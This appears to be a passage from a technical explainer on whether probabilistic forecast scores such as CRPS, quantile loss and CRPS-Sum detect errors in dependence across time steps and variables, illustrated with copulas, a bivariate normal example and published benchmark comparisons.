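# Whether probabilistic forecast scores detect dependence across time steps and variables

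## Joint forecasts, marginal forecasts and proper scores

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible future values of a quantity instead of giving one best guess. Power companies, weather services, retailers and banks make such forecasts for many time steps at once, and often for many variables. To compare forecasting methods, they use a score, which turns a forecast and the value that later occurred into a single number, and average it over many occasions. Most scores in everyday use evaluate each time step and each variable separately. A forecast can do well on all of these evaluations and still be wrong about how the time steps and variables depend on each other. Whether a given score detects that error depends partly on its mathematical properties and partly on how much test data is available.

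### Joint and marginal distributions

A marginal distribution gives the probabilities for one variable at one time step. A temperature forecast for tomorrow and the day after has two marginals, one for each day. The joint distribution gives the probabilities for both days taken together. Summing these probabilities over all values of one day's temperature gives the marginal for the other day. The marginals are not enough to recover the joint distribution, because they leave out the dependence, meaning how the values at different time steps or in different variables move together. Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is the most common measure of dependence, though it does not capture all of it.

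Some decisions need only the marginals. Minimize Regret's blog post *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* (2022) gives the example of whether a wind turbine will cover the electricity load in the next hour. The probability that it will be hot both tomorrow and the day after depends on the joint distribution, as does the answer to nearly any question about a total, a maximum, or the month in which a warehouse runs out of stock.

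### Quantiles and sample paths

Forecasting models differ in whether their output contains the dependence across time steps and variables. Many give quantiles for each time step. The 90% quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with probability 90%, and about nine quantiles describe one hour's marginal fairly well. Other models give sample paths, each a complete simulated future drawn from the joint forecast. A set of sample paths is an ensemble. Some models build a path step by step. They draw a value for the first hour, treat it as if it had happened, draw the second hour given the first, and continue to the end. Diffusion models generate all the hours of a path together by gradually turning random noise into a plausible future.

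The difference matters when forecasting a total. Suppose a manager has quantiles for each month's costs and wants a 50% interval for the year. Adding up the twelve 25% quantiles does not, in general, give the 25% quantile of the sum. With sample paths, the manager can add up each path and then take quantiles of the totals, which gives a range of 1760 to 2145 in the example from Minimize Regret. Means can be added directly. In OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates*, part of an online forecasting textbook, the mean forecasts for six months of Australian gas production sum to 281.8, and the average of 10,000 simulated six-month totals is 281.7. But the 80% interval for the total, 263 to 301, has to come from the simulations because its width depends on the correlations between the forecast errors.

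This matters for time series foundation models, which developers pretrain on many series and then apply to new ones without retraining. A transformer can output means, quantiles, a density or samples, depending on its forecasting layer and its loss (Chen and Wang, 2026, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*). Amazon's original Chronos model produced sample paths. Its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, produce quantiles, and their developers reported better accuracy and much faster inference after the change. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) describes this history and proves that the conversion works only from paths to quantiles. Sorting an ensemble's values at each step gives quantiles with no further assumptions, but building paths from quantiles requires information about dependence from another source.

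In *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that sampling each time step independently imposes one particular dependence structure, which the quantiles give no reason to prefer over any other. In *PathFM*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to generate complete paths because, they argue, the usual training loss for quantiles does not identify the joint properties.

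### Sklar's theorem

A theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959 makes the split between marginals and dependence exact. Any joint distribution consists of its marginals and a function, the copula, that joins them. For two quantities:

F(y₁, y₂) = C(F₁(y₁), F₂(y₂))

Here F₁(y₁) is the probability that the first quantity is at most y₁, F₂(y₂) is the probability that the second is at most y₂, and F(y₁, y₂) is the probability that both are true. More time steps or variables add more arguments. The copula C is itself a joint distribution, over numbers between 0 and 1 that each have a uniform marginal. Each number can be thought of as a rank, the share of a quantity's marginal distribution that lies below its value. If the marginals are continuous, the joint distribution has exactly one copula.

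Under the theorem, any copula can also be combined with any set of marginals to give a valid joint distribution. A fixed set of marginals is therefore compatible with a whole family of joint distributions, which *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* (2024) calls a Fréchet class. Members of this family can differ widely. For example, with the same marginals, the probability that two quantities both fall below their medians is 25% if they are independent, 50% if they always rise and fall together, and zero if one is always high when the other is low.

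"Right marginals, wrong copula" therefore means that the forecast and the truth belong to the same Fréchet class but have different copulas. Forecasters can introduce this error unintentionally when they correct each variable separately, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013) shows for temperature and pressure in Berlin and Hamburg. In a European weather ensemble of 50 simulations, temperatures in the two cities rose together and pressure tended to be low when temperature was high, as expected, but each variable had systematic errors. Correcting each variable separately removed those errors, but sampling from the corrected distributions lost the pattern. Arranging the corrected values in the rank order of the original 50 simulations restored it.

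### A running example

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a true correlation ρ of 0.8. They could be rescaled electricity demand in two neighbouring hours. A forecaster gets both marginals exactly right but treats the two quantities as independent. Ziel and Berk (2019) observe in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* that the correlation alone determines the copula of a bivariate normal distribution. The forecast's only error is therefore its correlation, which is 0 instead of 0.8.

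The variance of the total Y₁ + Y₂ is 2 + 2ρ. The 95% quantile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so the 95% quantile of the total is 1.645 × √(2 + 2ρ). The difference Y₁ − Y₂ has variance 2 − 2ρ, so its 95% quantile is 1.645 × √(2 − 2ρ).

| | Truth (ρ = 0.8) | Forecast (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile of Y₁ or Y₂ alone | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| 95% quantile of the total | 3.12 | 2.33 |
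| 95% quantile of the difference | 1.04 | 2.33 |
| Probability that both are above their mean | 40% | 25% |

An operator who relies on the forecast and holds a reserve of 2.33 for the two hours together expects to run short 5% of the time but actually runs short 11% of the time. Adding the two separate 95% quantiles does not fix this, because the result, 3.29, is correct only for a correlation of 1. The forecast is also underconfident about the difference between the two hours, which matters for planning how fast a plant must ramp up. Its range for that difference is more than twice as wide as it should be.

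*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes a manager of a network of solar plants who must decide a day ahead which plants to shut for maintenance and how much electricity to promise for each hour. Any shortfall brings a heavy fine. If the forecast misses the dependence between the plants' outputs, the manager may keep only the plants in one region running, where a single bank of cloud can reduce the output of all of them.

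### Scoring rules and propriety

A scoring rule is a function S(P, y) that takes a forecast distribution P and an outcome y and returns a number. With the convention that lower is better, the number is a penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain the central requirement through a forecaster's incentives. Suppose the forecaster believes that outcomes come from a distribution Q. Write S(P, Q) for the penalty that the forecaster then expects, on average, after announcing P. The rule should leave nothing to gain from announcing anything other than Q. A scoring rule is proper if

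S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. With a proper score no forecast beats the true distribution on average. With a strictly proper score none even ties with it. (Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, so their inequality points the other way. Most of the recent literature uses penalties.)

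The simplest case is a yes-or-no event. Let p be the forecast probability of rain, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if not. The Brier score is (p − y)². If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30, and no forecast does better than 0.7. If the score is instead the plain distance |p − y|, the honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, and a forecast of 1 has only 0.30. This second rule is improper because a forecaster can get a better expected score by exaggerating.

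Strict propriety is defined relative to a class of distributions. A score that is strictly proper for forecasts of a single number can be merely proper for the joint distribution of several time steps when it is averaged over them. A forecast with the wrong joint distribution can then tie with the true distribution for the best expected score.

### From propriety to detection

Let Q be the true joint distribution and P a forecast with the right marginals but the wrong copula. The expected difference between their scores is S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q), which statisticians call the divergence. Propriety guarantees that the divergence is not negative, but it doesn't establish whether the divergence is positive, how large it is, or whether it is distinguishable from noise.

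If a score uses only the marginals, the gap in the running example is zero, however large the test set is. A score that is strictly proper for joint distributions has a positive gap for every wrong copula. A score that uses only means and covariances detects the correlation of 0 in place of 0.8, but it cannot distinguish two forecasts with the same correlation that differ in how often extreme values coincide.

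People often report the gap as a percentage of the score, but that percentage is partly arbitrary. Waghmare and Ziegel treat two scoring rules as equivalent if one equals the other times a positive constant, plus a term that depends only on the outcome, because neither change affects which forecast scores better. But adding 10 to a score that averages 1 shrinks a 5% improvement to less than 0.5%. It is more informative to compare the gap with the gaps that the same score gives for other mistakes, such as a biased mean or too narrow a range. Real forecasts make several mistakes at once, and different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. A score whose gap for dependence is much smaller than its gaps for mistakes in the marginals will mostly rank models by their marginals.

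The score on any single day depends heavily on luck, so a wrong forecast will sometimes score better than the true distribution. Marcotte and colleagues stress that propriety holds only in expectation, whereas real evaluations use a limited number of outcomes. Suppose the score difference between the wrong forecast and the true one has mean δ and standard deviation s across independent cases. The average difference over n cases then has standard deviation s/√n. The power of the score is the probability that a test with a fixed false-alarm rate shows the wrong forecast to be worse. Under the usual normal approximation, 80% power with a 5% false-alarm rate requires about 6.2 × (s/δ)² cases, which is 25 if δ is half of s and about 620 if it is a tenth. Five of the six standard benchmark datasets that Marcotte and colleagues list had only five or seven test windows in typical use.

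The advantage of the ratio δ/s over the percentage is that equivalent scores have the same ratio. A term that depends only on the outcome cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and a constant factor multiplies δ and s equally. Ziel and Berk likewise argue that a score's sensitivity alone indicates little about its ability to discriminate, and they add the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average score difference by its estimated standard error. The less a score varies, the smaller the average difference it can detect, so a score with a large difference can still have low power if it is erratic. Ensembles add further noise, since a score computed from 100 sample paths only estimates the score of the distribution that produced them.

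## Why quantile loss and CRPS cannot see dependence

Quantile loss and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are standard scores for probabilistic forecasts of a single number. When a forecast covers many time steps and variables, people usually sum or average the separate scores, each of which uses only the forecast and outcome for one variable at one time step.

### Quantile loss

Quantile loss, or pinball loss, scores one forecast quantile. For a level α, a forecast quantile q and an outcome y, it is

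QL_α(q, y) = α(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if y < q.

At the 90% level, the quantile loss is 9 for an outcome 10 units above the forecast and 1 for an outcome 10 units below it. This asymmetry gives the true 90% quantile the lowest expected loss. If a forecaster raises the forecast q slightly, the loss grows at a rate of 0.1 when the outcome is below q and shrinks at a rate of 0.9 when it is above. These changes cancel on average when the outcome has a 90% probability of being below q, so q is then the 90% quantile.

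Weighted quantile loss adds up the quantile losses over all series and time steps, divides by the sum of the absolute observed values, and averages over several quantile levels. The division makes scores comparable across datasets with different units. Some definitions also include a factor of 2. *AutoGluon-TimeSeries* (2023), which describes a library that selects and combines forecasting models automatically, includes it and averages over the nine levels from 10% to 90%. *TimeRSI* (2026), a paper on deploying time series foundation models with AI agents, omits it in the version it gives for the benchmark fev-bench. Omitting the factor halves the score but doesn't change the ranking.

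The denominator is the same for every forecast of the same window, so it adds no information about a forecast's dependence structure. When an evaluator averages the ratios over many windows, windows with low observed values get more weight, which can pull the best-scoring forecast slightly away from the true quantiles.

### CRPS

Nine quantiles leave the rest of a marginal distribution open. CRPS, which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976, scores all of it. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let 1{y ≤ z} be 1 if the outcome is in fact at most z and 0 if not. Then

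CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

For each threshold z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score of the forecast for the event "the outcome is at most z". CRPS integrates these scores over all thresholds.

This form shows why the score is strictly proper when the outcome is a single number. If the true distribution is G, the expected value of the expression inside the integral is (F(z) − G(z))² + G(z)(1 − G(z)). The second term does not depend on the forecast, so forecasting F instead of G raises the expected score by ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz. *Distributional regression* (2024) notes that this is zero only if F and G are the same distribution.

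Two other forms give the same number. One is quantile loss integrated over all levels, times two:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ QL_α(F⁻¹(α), y) dα,

where F⁻¹(α) is the forecast quantile at level α. The other uses two independent draws X and X′ from the forecast:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between the forecast's draws and the outcome. On its own, it would favor putting all the probability on the median. CRPS offsets this by subtracting the second term, half the average distance between two draws, which grows with the forecast's spread. If the forecast is a single value, the second term is zero and CRPS is the absolute error.

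As a check, take a standard normal forecast and an outcome of exactly 0. The average distance of a draw from 0 is 0.798, and the average distance between two draws is 1.128. CRPS is the first minus half the second, or 0.798 − 0.564 = 0.234. The quantile losses at the nine levels from 10% to 90% average 0.123, and doubling that gives 0.247. This is about 6% too high because the nine levels leave out the outermost quantiles, whose losses are small for this outcome.

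*Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues, 2022) used the same case to compare ways of estimating CRPS with 200 to 5,000 samples. All the methods came close to the exact value. Estimating the two expectations from samples was noisier than putting the samples' empirical distribution into the integral. The quantile method worked well with more than 20 levels and about 500 samples.

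*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) lists exact CRPS formulas for many standard distributions, so these need no sampling. Models that output sample paths usually have no such formula, and in practice their CRPS estimates are often coarser than in that comparison. *ProbRes* (2026), for example, estimates nine quantiles from 100 samples and, for multivariate series, sums the resulting CRPS over the elements.

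### Why the copula drops out of the sum

Number all the combinations of time step and variable from 1 to d. Let P be the joint forecast, with marginals P₁, …, P_d, and let Q be the true joint distribution, with marginals Q₁, …, Q_d. The summed score for an outcome y = (y₁, …, y_d) is

S(P, y) = CRPS(P₁, y₁) + … + CRPS(P_d, y_d).

The right-hand side depends on P only through its marginals. Two joint forecasts with the same marginals therefore get the same score on every outcome, not only on average.

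To find the best forecast, take the expected value over outcomes from Q. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the components are independent. Each term involves only one component of the outcome, so

S(P, Q) = S(P₁, Q₁) + … + S(P_d, Q_d),

where S(P_i, Q_i) is the expected CRPS of the forecast P_i when outcomes follow Q_i. Because CRPS is strictly proper for one number, each term is smallest when P_i = Q_i and only then. The forecaster can choose each marginal freely, so the whole sum is smallest exactly when all d marginals are right.

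By Sklar's theorem, any copula can join the marginals Q₁, …, Q_d into a valid joint distribution. All of these distributions, including the true one, reach the minimum expected score, so the summed score is proper but not strictly proper for the joint distribution.

The argument still holds when each time step has a different positive weight, as Ziel and Berk allow. It also applies to quantile loss and to sums of any other score computed on one component at a time. *Teger* (2026), a paper on traffic forecasting, makes the same point about average CRPS and adds a second score, the CRPS of the total over all series, which does depend on the correlations between the series.

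*Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) gives the average distance between two independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ as 2σ/√π. When the forecast is correct, the outcome is another independent draw from it, so the first term of CRPS averages 2σ/√π. Subtracting the second term, which is half of that, leaves an expected CRPS of σ/√π. In the running example, σ = 1, so the expected CRPS is 0.564 for each quantity and 1.128 for the two together. This total is the same for the true forecast (correlation 0.8), the independent forecast and a forecast with correlation −0.8.

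The two forecasts get the same score on every outcome, so the penalty for the wrong dependence and the standard deviation s of the score difference are both exactly zero. Estimating the scores from two separate sets of samples adds some noise to the difference, but the noise favours neither forecast. Marcotte and colleagues removed all correlations from a solar power forecast and found that CRPS had a power of 0.05, equal to the false-alarm rate of their test.

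Because a forecast with the wrong dependence can tie with the true distribution, it can also score better than a more useful forecast. Suppose a second forecaster has the correct correlation of 0.8 but makes both standard deviations 10% too large. The expected summed CRPS of this forecast is 1.131, slightly worse than the independent forecast's 1.128. But an operator who sets the reserve for the two-hour total at the second forecast's 95% quantile would run short about 3.5% of the time, which is closer to the intended 5% than the independent forecast's 11%.

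### A shuffling control

The same invariance gives a way to measure how much a model's dependence structure contributes to a result. In *Evaluating Generative Time-Series Models on Data with Point Masses*, Xu (2026) randomly shuffles the values across a model's sample paths, independently at each time step. Three paths over two steps, (1, 2), (5, 6) and (9, 10), might become (1, 10), (5, 2) and (9, 6). The values are still 1, 5 and 9 at the first step and 2, 6 and 10 at the second, so the empirical marginals and CRPS don't change. But the shuffle removes any tendency of high values to follow high values.

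Xu computed CRPS before and after shuffling and found a difference of zero, up to rounding error, on every dataset. Xu averaged the second term, the distance between two draws, over all pairs, so the order of the draws did not affect it. Computing this average directly takes a number of operations that grows with the square of the ensemble size, so Xu sorted the values first, which gives the same result much faster.

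A common shortcut for estimating CRPS is to use only some of the pairs. Ziel and Berk describe a version that matches each path in the first half of the ensemble with one in the second half, which gives independent differences with little computation. Suppose the four values for one hour are 0, 1, 2 and 10. The average distance over all six pairs is 5.17. If 0 is matched with 1 and 2 with 10, the average is 4.5. After a shuffle, 0 might be matched with 10 and 1 with 2, which gives 5.5. The estimated CRPS then changes even though the true CRPS of the ensemble has not. Xu saw spurious differences of about 0.01 with random pairing and warns that they are easy to mistake for a real effect.

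Drawing new paths instead of rearranging the old ones also causes small differences in the marginal CRPS, because the values differ. Choi and colleagues found that with 100 paths these differences shrank to less than 0.02% of the marginal CRPS, while scores for the joint distribution still improved substantially.

Xu applied the control to data with many exact zeros, such as rainfall, ride requests and orders for spare parts. The main model was a conditional flow, which turns random noise into complete paths through a learned continuous transformation. Xu tested whether it reproduced the lengths of dry spells, or unbroken runs of zeros. On the rideshare dataset, the model's dry spells averaged 5.8 steps, while those in the data averaged 26.7.

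Xu measured the error by the Wasserstein distance between the forecast and observed distributions of spell length, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Averaged over five training runs, the error was 19.8 for the flow's own paths and 21.0 after shuffling. Shuffling destroyed the dependence but changed the error little, because the model had learned almost no dependence that was useful for dry spells.

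On the rideshare data, however, both CRPS and spell-length distance favoured a simpler model over the flow, whose dry spells were short. The simpler model, which predicts one step at a time whether the next value is zero, had a CRPS of 2.27 against the flow's 3.11, and a distance of only 0.13. The flow's marginals were probably wrong as well. The rain data isolate the dependence better. There, shuffling more than tripled the distance, from 0.33 to 1.12, without changing CRPS. On the Uber data, the two scores disagreed. The flow had the best CRPS of seven models, 3.10 against 8.79 for the step-by-step model, but its spell-length distance was three times as large.

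On the spare-parts data, shuffling reduced the distance from 0.37 to 0.28, so the dependence the flow had learned made its dry spells less accurate than no dependence would have. These comparisons cover only dry spells, so a flow whose dry spells do not change under shuffling may still have learned something about seasons or the sizes of the non-zero values.

### Forecasts made one step at a time

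The same score does penalise ignoring the past if the forecaster observes each outcome before forecasting the next, rather than issuing all the marginals at once. Statisticians call the total a prequential ("predictive sequential") score. *Prequential posteriors* (2025) defines it as the sum of S(Q_t, Y_t) over all times t, where Q_t is the model's distribution for Y_t given the values observed before t.

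Consider a first-order autoregressive series, or AR(1), in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus independent normal noise. The series has variance 1 if the noise has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or standard deviation 0.6. The ideal forecast for the next value is normal with mean 0.8 times the latest observation and standard deviation 0.6, and its expected CRPS is 0.6/√π = 0.339. A forecaster who ignores the past and always forecasts a standard normal distribution matches the long-run distribution of the series, but has an expected CRPS of 0.564, two thirds worse.

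Two neighbouring values of this series have the same joint distribution as Y₁ and Y₂ in the running example. If both forecasts are due before Y₁ occurs, the true and the independent forecast both score 1.128. If the forecast for Y₂ is due after Y₁ is known, the true forecast scores 0.564 + 0.339 = 0.903 and the independent one still scores 1.128. The scoring rule is the same in both cases, but in the second the forecaster has to forecast the distribution of Y₂ given Y₁, which depends on the correlation.

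Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues (2021) prove the general result in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization*, and *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) states it too. For any given past, a strictly proper score is best on average when the forecast for the next value equals the true conditional distribution. This remains true after averaging over all the pasts that can occur and adding up the time steps. A forecaster can only reach the minimum by getting the first marginal and every later conditional distribution right. Together these determine the joint distribution, because its density is their product:

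p(y₁, …, y_T) = p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁) … p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

The prequential score is therefore strictly proper for the whole sequence.

The proof needs a score that is strictly proper for the joint distribution of everything observed at one time step. CRPS summed over several variables does not meet this requirement because it does not measure the dependence between them. For example, hourly forecasts for ten wind farms could use past observations perfectly but treat the farms' remaining errors as independent, and the summed CRPS would not penalize them even if those errors were correlated.

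### Paths from a single starting point

Most operational forecasts cover several time steps at once. At noon, a grid operator planning the next day needs forecasts for all 24 hours, based on the information available then. An evaluator then scores each hour's marginal distribution given that information. The score does not use the conditional distributions from one hour to the next.

For the AR(1) series, starting from a known value, the forecasts for the first two steps have standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.768. Their expected CRPS values are 0.339 and 0.434, which total 0.772 when added before rounding. A model that draws paths from the true joint distribution gets this total, and so does one that draws the two steps independently from the same marginals. But the sum of the two steps has a standard deviation of 1.24 under the true distribution and only 0.97 under independence. Both models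 use the starting value correctly. Scoring forecasts from many starting points tests that use repeatedly, but never tests how the later steps depend on each other.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify the same limit for forecasts always made a fixed number of steps ahead. With a lead of two steps, a forecaster never uses the value in between, so the score cannot distinguish two processes that differ only in the influence of that value. For example, an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.8 and one with coefficient −0.8 have the same two-step forecast, because both coefficients square to 0.64, even though neighbouring values tend to be close together in the first series and to have opposite signs in the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues recover strict propriety by considering only processes in which the values in between have no influence, which excludes both series.

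If a model builds its paths one step at a time, one-step evaluation is still informative about the paths, because they are right if all the model's conditional distributions are right. In practice the distributions are only approximately right. The evaluation gives the model real observations at every step, but a simulated path continues from the model's own earlier draws, so small errors can accumulate over a long horizon. A model that outputs quantiles for all 24 hours at once doesn't provide these conditional distributions.

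It is also possible to apply the one-step idea to a joint forecast from a single starting point, if the forecast has a usable formula. Roordink and Hess (2024) propose this in *Scoring rule nets* under the name conditional CRPS. For two quantities, the evaluator scores the forecast's marginal for Y₁, then inserts the observed y₁ into the joint forecast and scores the resulting distribution for Y₂:

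CRPS(P(Y₁), y₁) + CRPS(P(Y₂ | Y₁ = y₁), y₂).

In the running example, this again gives 0.903 for the truth and 1.128 for the independent forecast. With more components, the score is strictly proper if the evaluator conditions each component on all those before it and the distributions are either discrete or have a density. Roordink and Hess show that no version of the score is strictly proper for every distribution with a finite mean. In practice, an ensemble of 100 paths almost never contains one that passes exactly through y₁, so the evaluator must get the conditional distribution from the model or estimate it.

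## CRPS applied to sums, maxima and other summaries

The simplest way to make CRPS respond to dependence is to choose a number that summarizes the whole path, such as the total over all variables, the highest value of the day or the difference between the values at two hours, and apply CRPS to that. Each sample path gives one forecast value of the summary, and CRPS scores these values against the one computed from the outcome.

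For example, the paths (1, 2), (5, 6) and (9, 10) have totals of 3, 11 and 19. If the outcome is (9, 10), the CRPS of the total is 4.44. Shuffling the paths into (1, 10), (5, 2) and (9, 6) leaves the values at each step unchanged, but the totals become 11, 7 and 15, and the CRPS of the total rises to 6.22.

### Transformation and aggregation

Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, turn this idea into a general framework. Let T be the function that computes the summary, and let T(P) be the distribution of the summary under the joint forecast P. The new score is

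S_T(P, y) = S(T(P), T(y)).

If S is proper, so is S_T. When outcomes follow the true distribution Q, their summaries follow T(Q), so forecasting Q also gives the true distribution of the summary, and no other distribution has a better expected score.

Strict propriety usually does not carry over, because almost every useful summary T gives some different paths the same value. It does carry over if S is strictly proper and T gives every path a different value. The total, for example, is 11 for both (1, 10) and (5, 6). When the total is scored, two joint forecasts get the same score whenever they imply the same distribution of the total, however much they differ otherwise.

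The framework also aggregates scores. A weighted sum of proper scores is proper, and it is strictly proper if at least one score with a positive weight is. Many scores have this form, including CRPS summed over time steps, where each transformation picks out one value, and the variogram score, which uses differences between pairs of values. Adding a strictly proper score with a tiny weight is enough to make the sum strictly proper, but it adds almost nothing to the power.

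Pic and colleagues recommend using several simple scores alongside a strictly proper one because the simple ones are easier to interpret. For example, a better score for total rainfall over a river catchment points to a better forecast of that total, while a better strictly proper score doesn't show which part of the forecast improved. They also cite Bolin and Wallin's (2023) warning that adding up scores gives more weight to quantities with a larger scale.

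By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all weighted sums determine the joint distribution, but the distributions of a few summaries generally do not. An evaluator who scores only the unweighted total tests just one of these sums.

### CRPS-Sum

Machine learning researchers mostly use that one. Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues introduced CRPS-Sum in 2019 in *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes*. Their model, GP-Copula, combines a recurrent neural network with a normal copula and forecasts up to 2,000 series together. They reported plain CRPS for each series and added CRPS-Sum "to account for joint effect":

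CRPS-Sum = average over t of CRPS(F_sum,t , y₁,t + … + y_d,t).

Here F_sum,t is the forecast distribution of the sum over all d variables at time t. They estimated it by drawing 400 sample paths, adding up the variables within each path and taking ten quantiles of the sums.

CRPS-Sum adds up the variables at each time step, scores the sum, and then averages the scores over time. It therefore responds to dependence between variables at the same time step but not to dependence between time steps. If an evaluator shuffles the paths separately at each step, keeping each path's variables together, the score does not change.

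CRPS-Sum can also fall while plain CRPS rises. When Salinas and colleagues reimplemented GP-Copula, its CRPS-Sum on page views for 2,000 Wikipedia articles fell from 0.086 to 0.055, while its plain CRPS rose slightly, from 0.236 to 0.244. Because the sum uses the original units, the most-viewed pages influence it most.

CRPS-Sum spread quickly and is still in use. Hu, Han and Liu (2026) used it in *Deterministic Prediction as Global Velocity* for their main comparison of 12 forecasting models on six datasets. They say it evaluates each dimension independently, which is true of plain CRPS but not of CRPS-Sum.

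### The penalty in the running example

In the running example, both the true total and the forecast total are normal with mean 0, so the expected score has a simple formula. Let σ be the true standard deviation of the total and s the forecast one. The difference between a forecast draw and an outcome is normal with variance s² + σ², and its average absolute size is √(2/π) × √(s² + σ²). Subtracting half the average distance between two forecast draws gives

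expected CRPS = √(2/π) × √(s² + σ²) − s/√π.

The true total has variance 2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, but the independent forecast gives it a variance of 2. The expected score is 1.070 for the true forecast and 1.090 for the independent one, so ignoring a correlation of 0.8 raises the expected score by about 1.8%. If the true correlation is −0.8, the variance of the total is only 0.4, and ignoring the correlation raises the expected score from 0.357 to 0.438, or about 23%.

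The reason for the asymmetry is that the relative penalty depends only on the ratio r = s/σ:

relative penalty = √(2(1 + r²)) − 1 − r.

Ignoring a positive correlation between two such variables makes the forecast total too narrow. Even at a correlation of 1, however, the true standard deviation is only √2 times the forecast one, and the penalty is 2.5%. Ignoring a negative correlation makes the forecast total too wide. The ratio of the forecast standard deviation to the true one then has no upper limit, because the true one approaches zero as the correlation approaches −1. At a correlation of −0.8, the forecast standard deviation is 2.2 times the true one.

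The smaller score in the denominator explains only part of the contrast, since the absolute penalty is also four times as large at a correlation of −0.8 as at 0.8. The number of cases needed to detect the error does not depend on how the score is scaled, and it differs even more. At a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, detection takes about 220 independent cases at 0.8 and about 12 at −0.8.

For comparison, a forecast with the correct correlation of 0.8 but with both means wrong by 0.18 standard deviations also has a CRPS-Sum penalty of 1.8%. So for two positively correlated quantities, CRPS-Sum penalizes a modest bias as much as missing the dependence entirely.

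Other summaries have different weak points. The table shows the penalty for the same independent forecast.

| Summary scored with CRPS | True correlation 0.8 | True correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Y₁ or Y₂ alone | 0% | 0% |
| Total, Y₁ + Y₂ | 1.8% | 23% |
| Difference, Y₁ − Y₂ | 23% | 1.8% |
| Larger of the two | about 6% | about 5% |

The results for the total and the difference swap because changing the sign of Y₂ turns one into the other. Adding the two scores gives a penalty of about 7% in both cases.

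### More than two variables

The response to positive correlation is weak in the two-variable case partly because there are so few variables. Suppose d variables each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation 0.8. Their total has variance d(1 + 0.8(d − 1)), but a forecast that assumes independence gives only d. The penalty is 6.6% for four variables, 13% for eight and 31% for a hundred. Small correlations add up in a large total, so CRPS-Sum is fairly good at detecting that a model has missed a movement shared by many series.

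CRPS-Sum is much worse at detecting which series move together. For normal forecasts, the correlations affect the total only through its variance. An electricity dataset with 370 customers has 68,265 pairwise correlations, which CRPS-Sum reduces to that one number for each hour. If three normal variables each have variance 1 and only the first and second are correlated, a forecast that instead correlates the first and third equally strongly gives the total the same variance, so it gets the same score as the correct forecast.

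Errors in the marginals can also offset errors in the dependence. In the running example, a forecaster who treats the quantities as independent but gives each a standard deviation of 1.34 instead of 1 gets the correct variance for the sum, 3.6. This forecast has the best possible CRPS-Sum even though both marginals and the correlation are wrong. Plain CRPS would detect the wrong marginals, with a penalty of about 2.5%, so there is good reason to report both scores.

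### The 2022 tests of CRPS-Sum

Koochali and colleagues were the first to study these weaknesses systematically, in 2022. At the time, several well-known papers relied mainly on CRPS-Sum, and some did not report plain CRPS at all. They simulated two standard normal variables with true correlations from −1 to 1 and scored forecasts with other correlations on 16,384 windows of 512 observations each. They compared CRPS-Sum with the energy score, which uses distances between whole vectors. The energy score responded symmetrically to positive and negative correlations, while CRPS-Sum responded strongly when the true correlation was negative and hardly at all when it was positive, as the formula above implies.

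They concluded that CRPS-Sum is hard to interpret because in practice nobody knows the true correlation. This is a fair objection to using it as a general measure of dependence. The objection matters less to a grid operator whose decision depends only on total demand, because the score measures how well the model forecasts that total.

Their next case was two variables with a correlation of −1, where one is always the negative of the other and their sum is always zero. Any forecast whose paths also sum to zero gets a perfect score, even if each variable in it varies ten times too much.

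The best-known test used daily exchange rates for eight currencies from 1990 to 2016. Koochali and colleagues built a deliberately bad model. For every currency, it forecast the average of the eight currencies' latest rates, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001. They compared it with the published GP-Copula model and with a second noise model that repeated each currency's own latest rate. Lower scores are better.

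| Score | GP-Copula | Same average for every currency | Own latest rate for each currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS-Sum | 0.0070 | 0.0049 | 0.0048 |
| Plain CRPS | 0.0092 | 0.4425 | 0.0077 |
| Energy score | 0.0043 | 0.2037 | 0.0032 |

The first noise model was wrong about almost every currency, but its forecast of the sum was still good because eight times the average of the latest rates equals their sum. It scored better than GP-Copula on CRPS-Sum, although its plain CRPS was almost 50 times worse.

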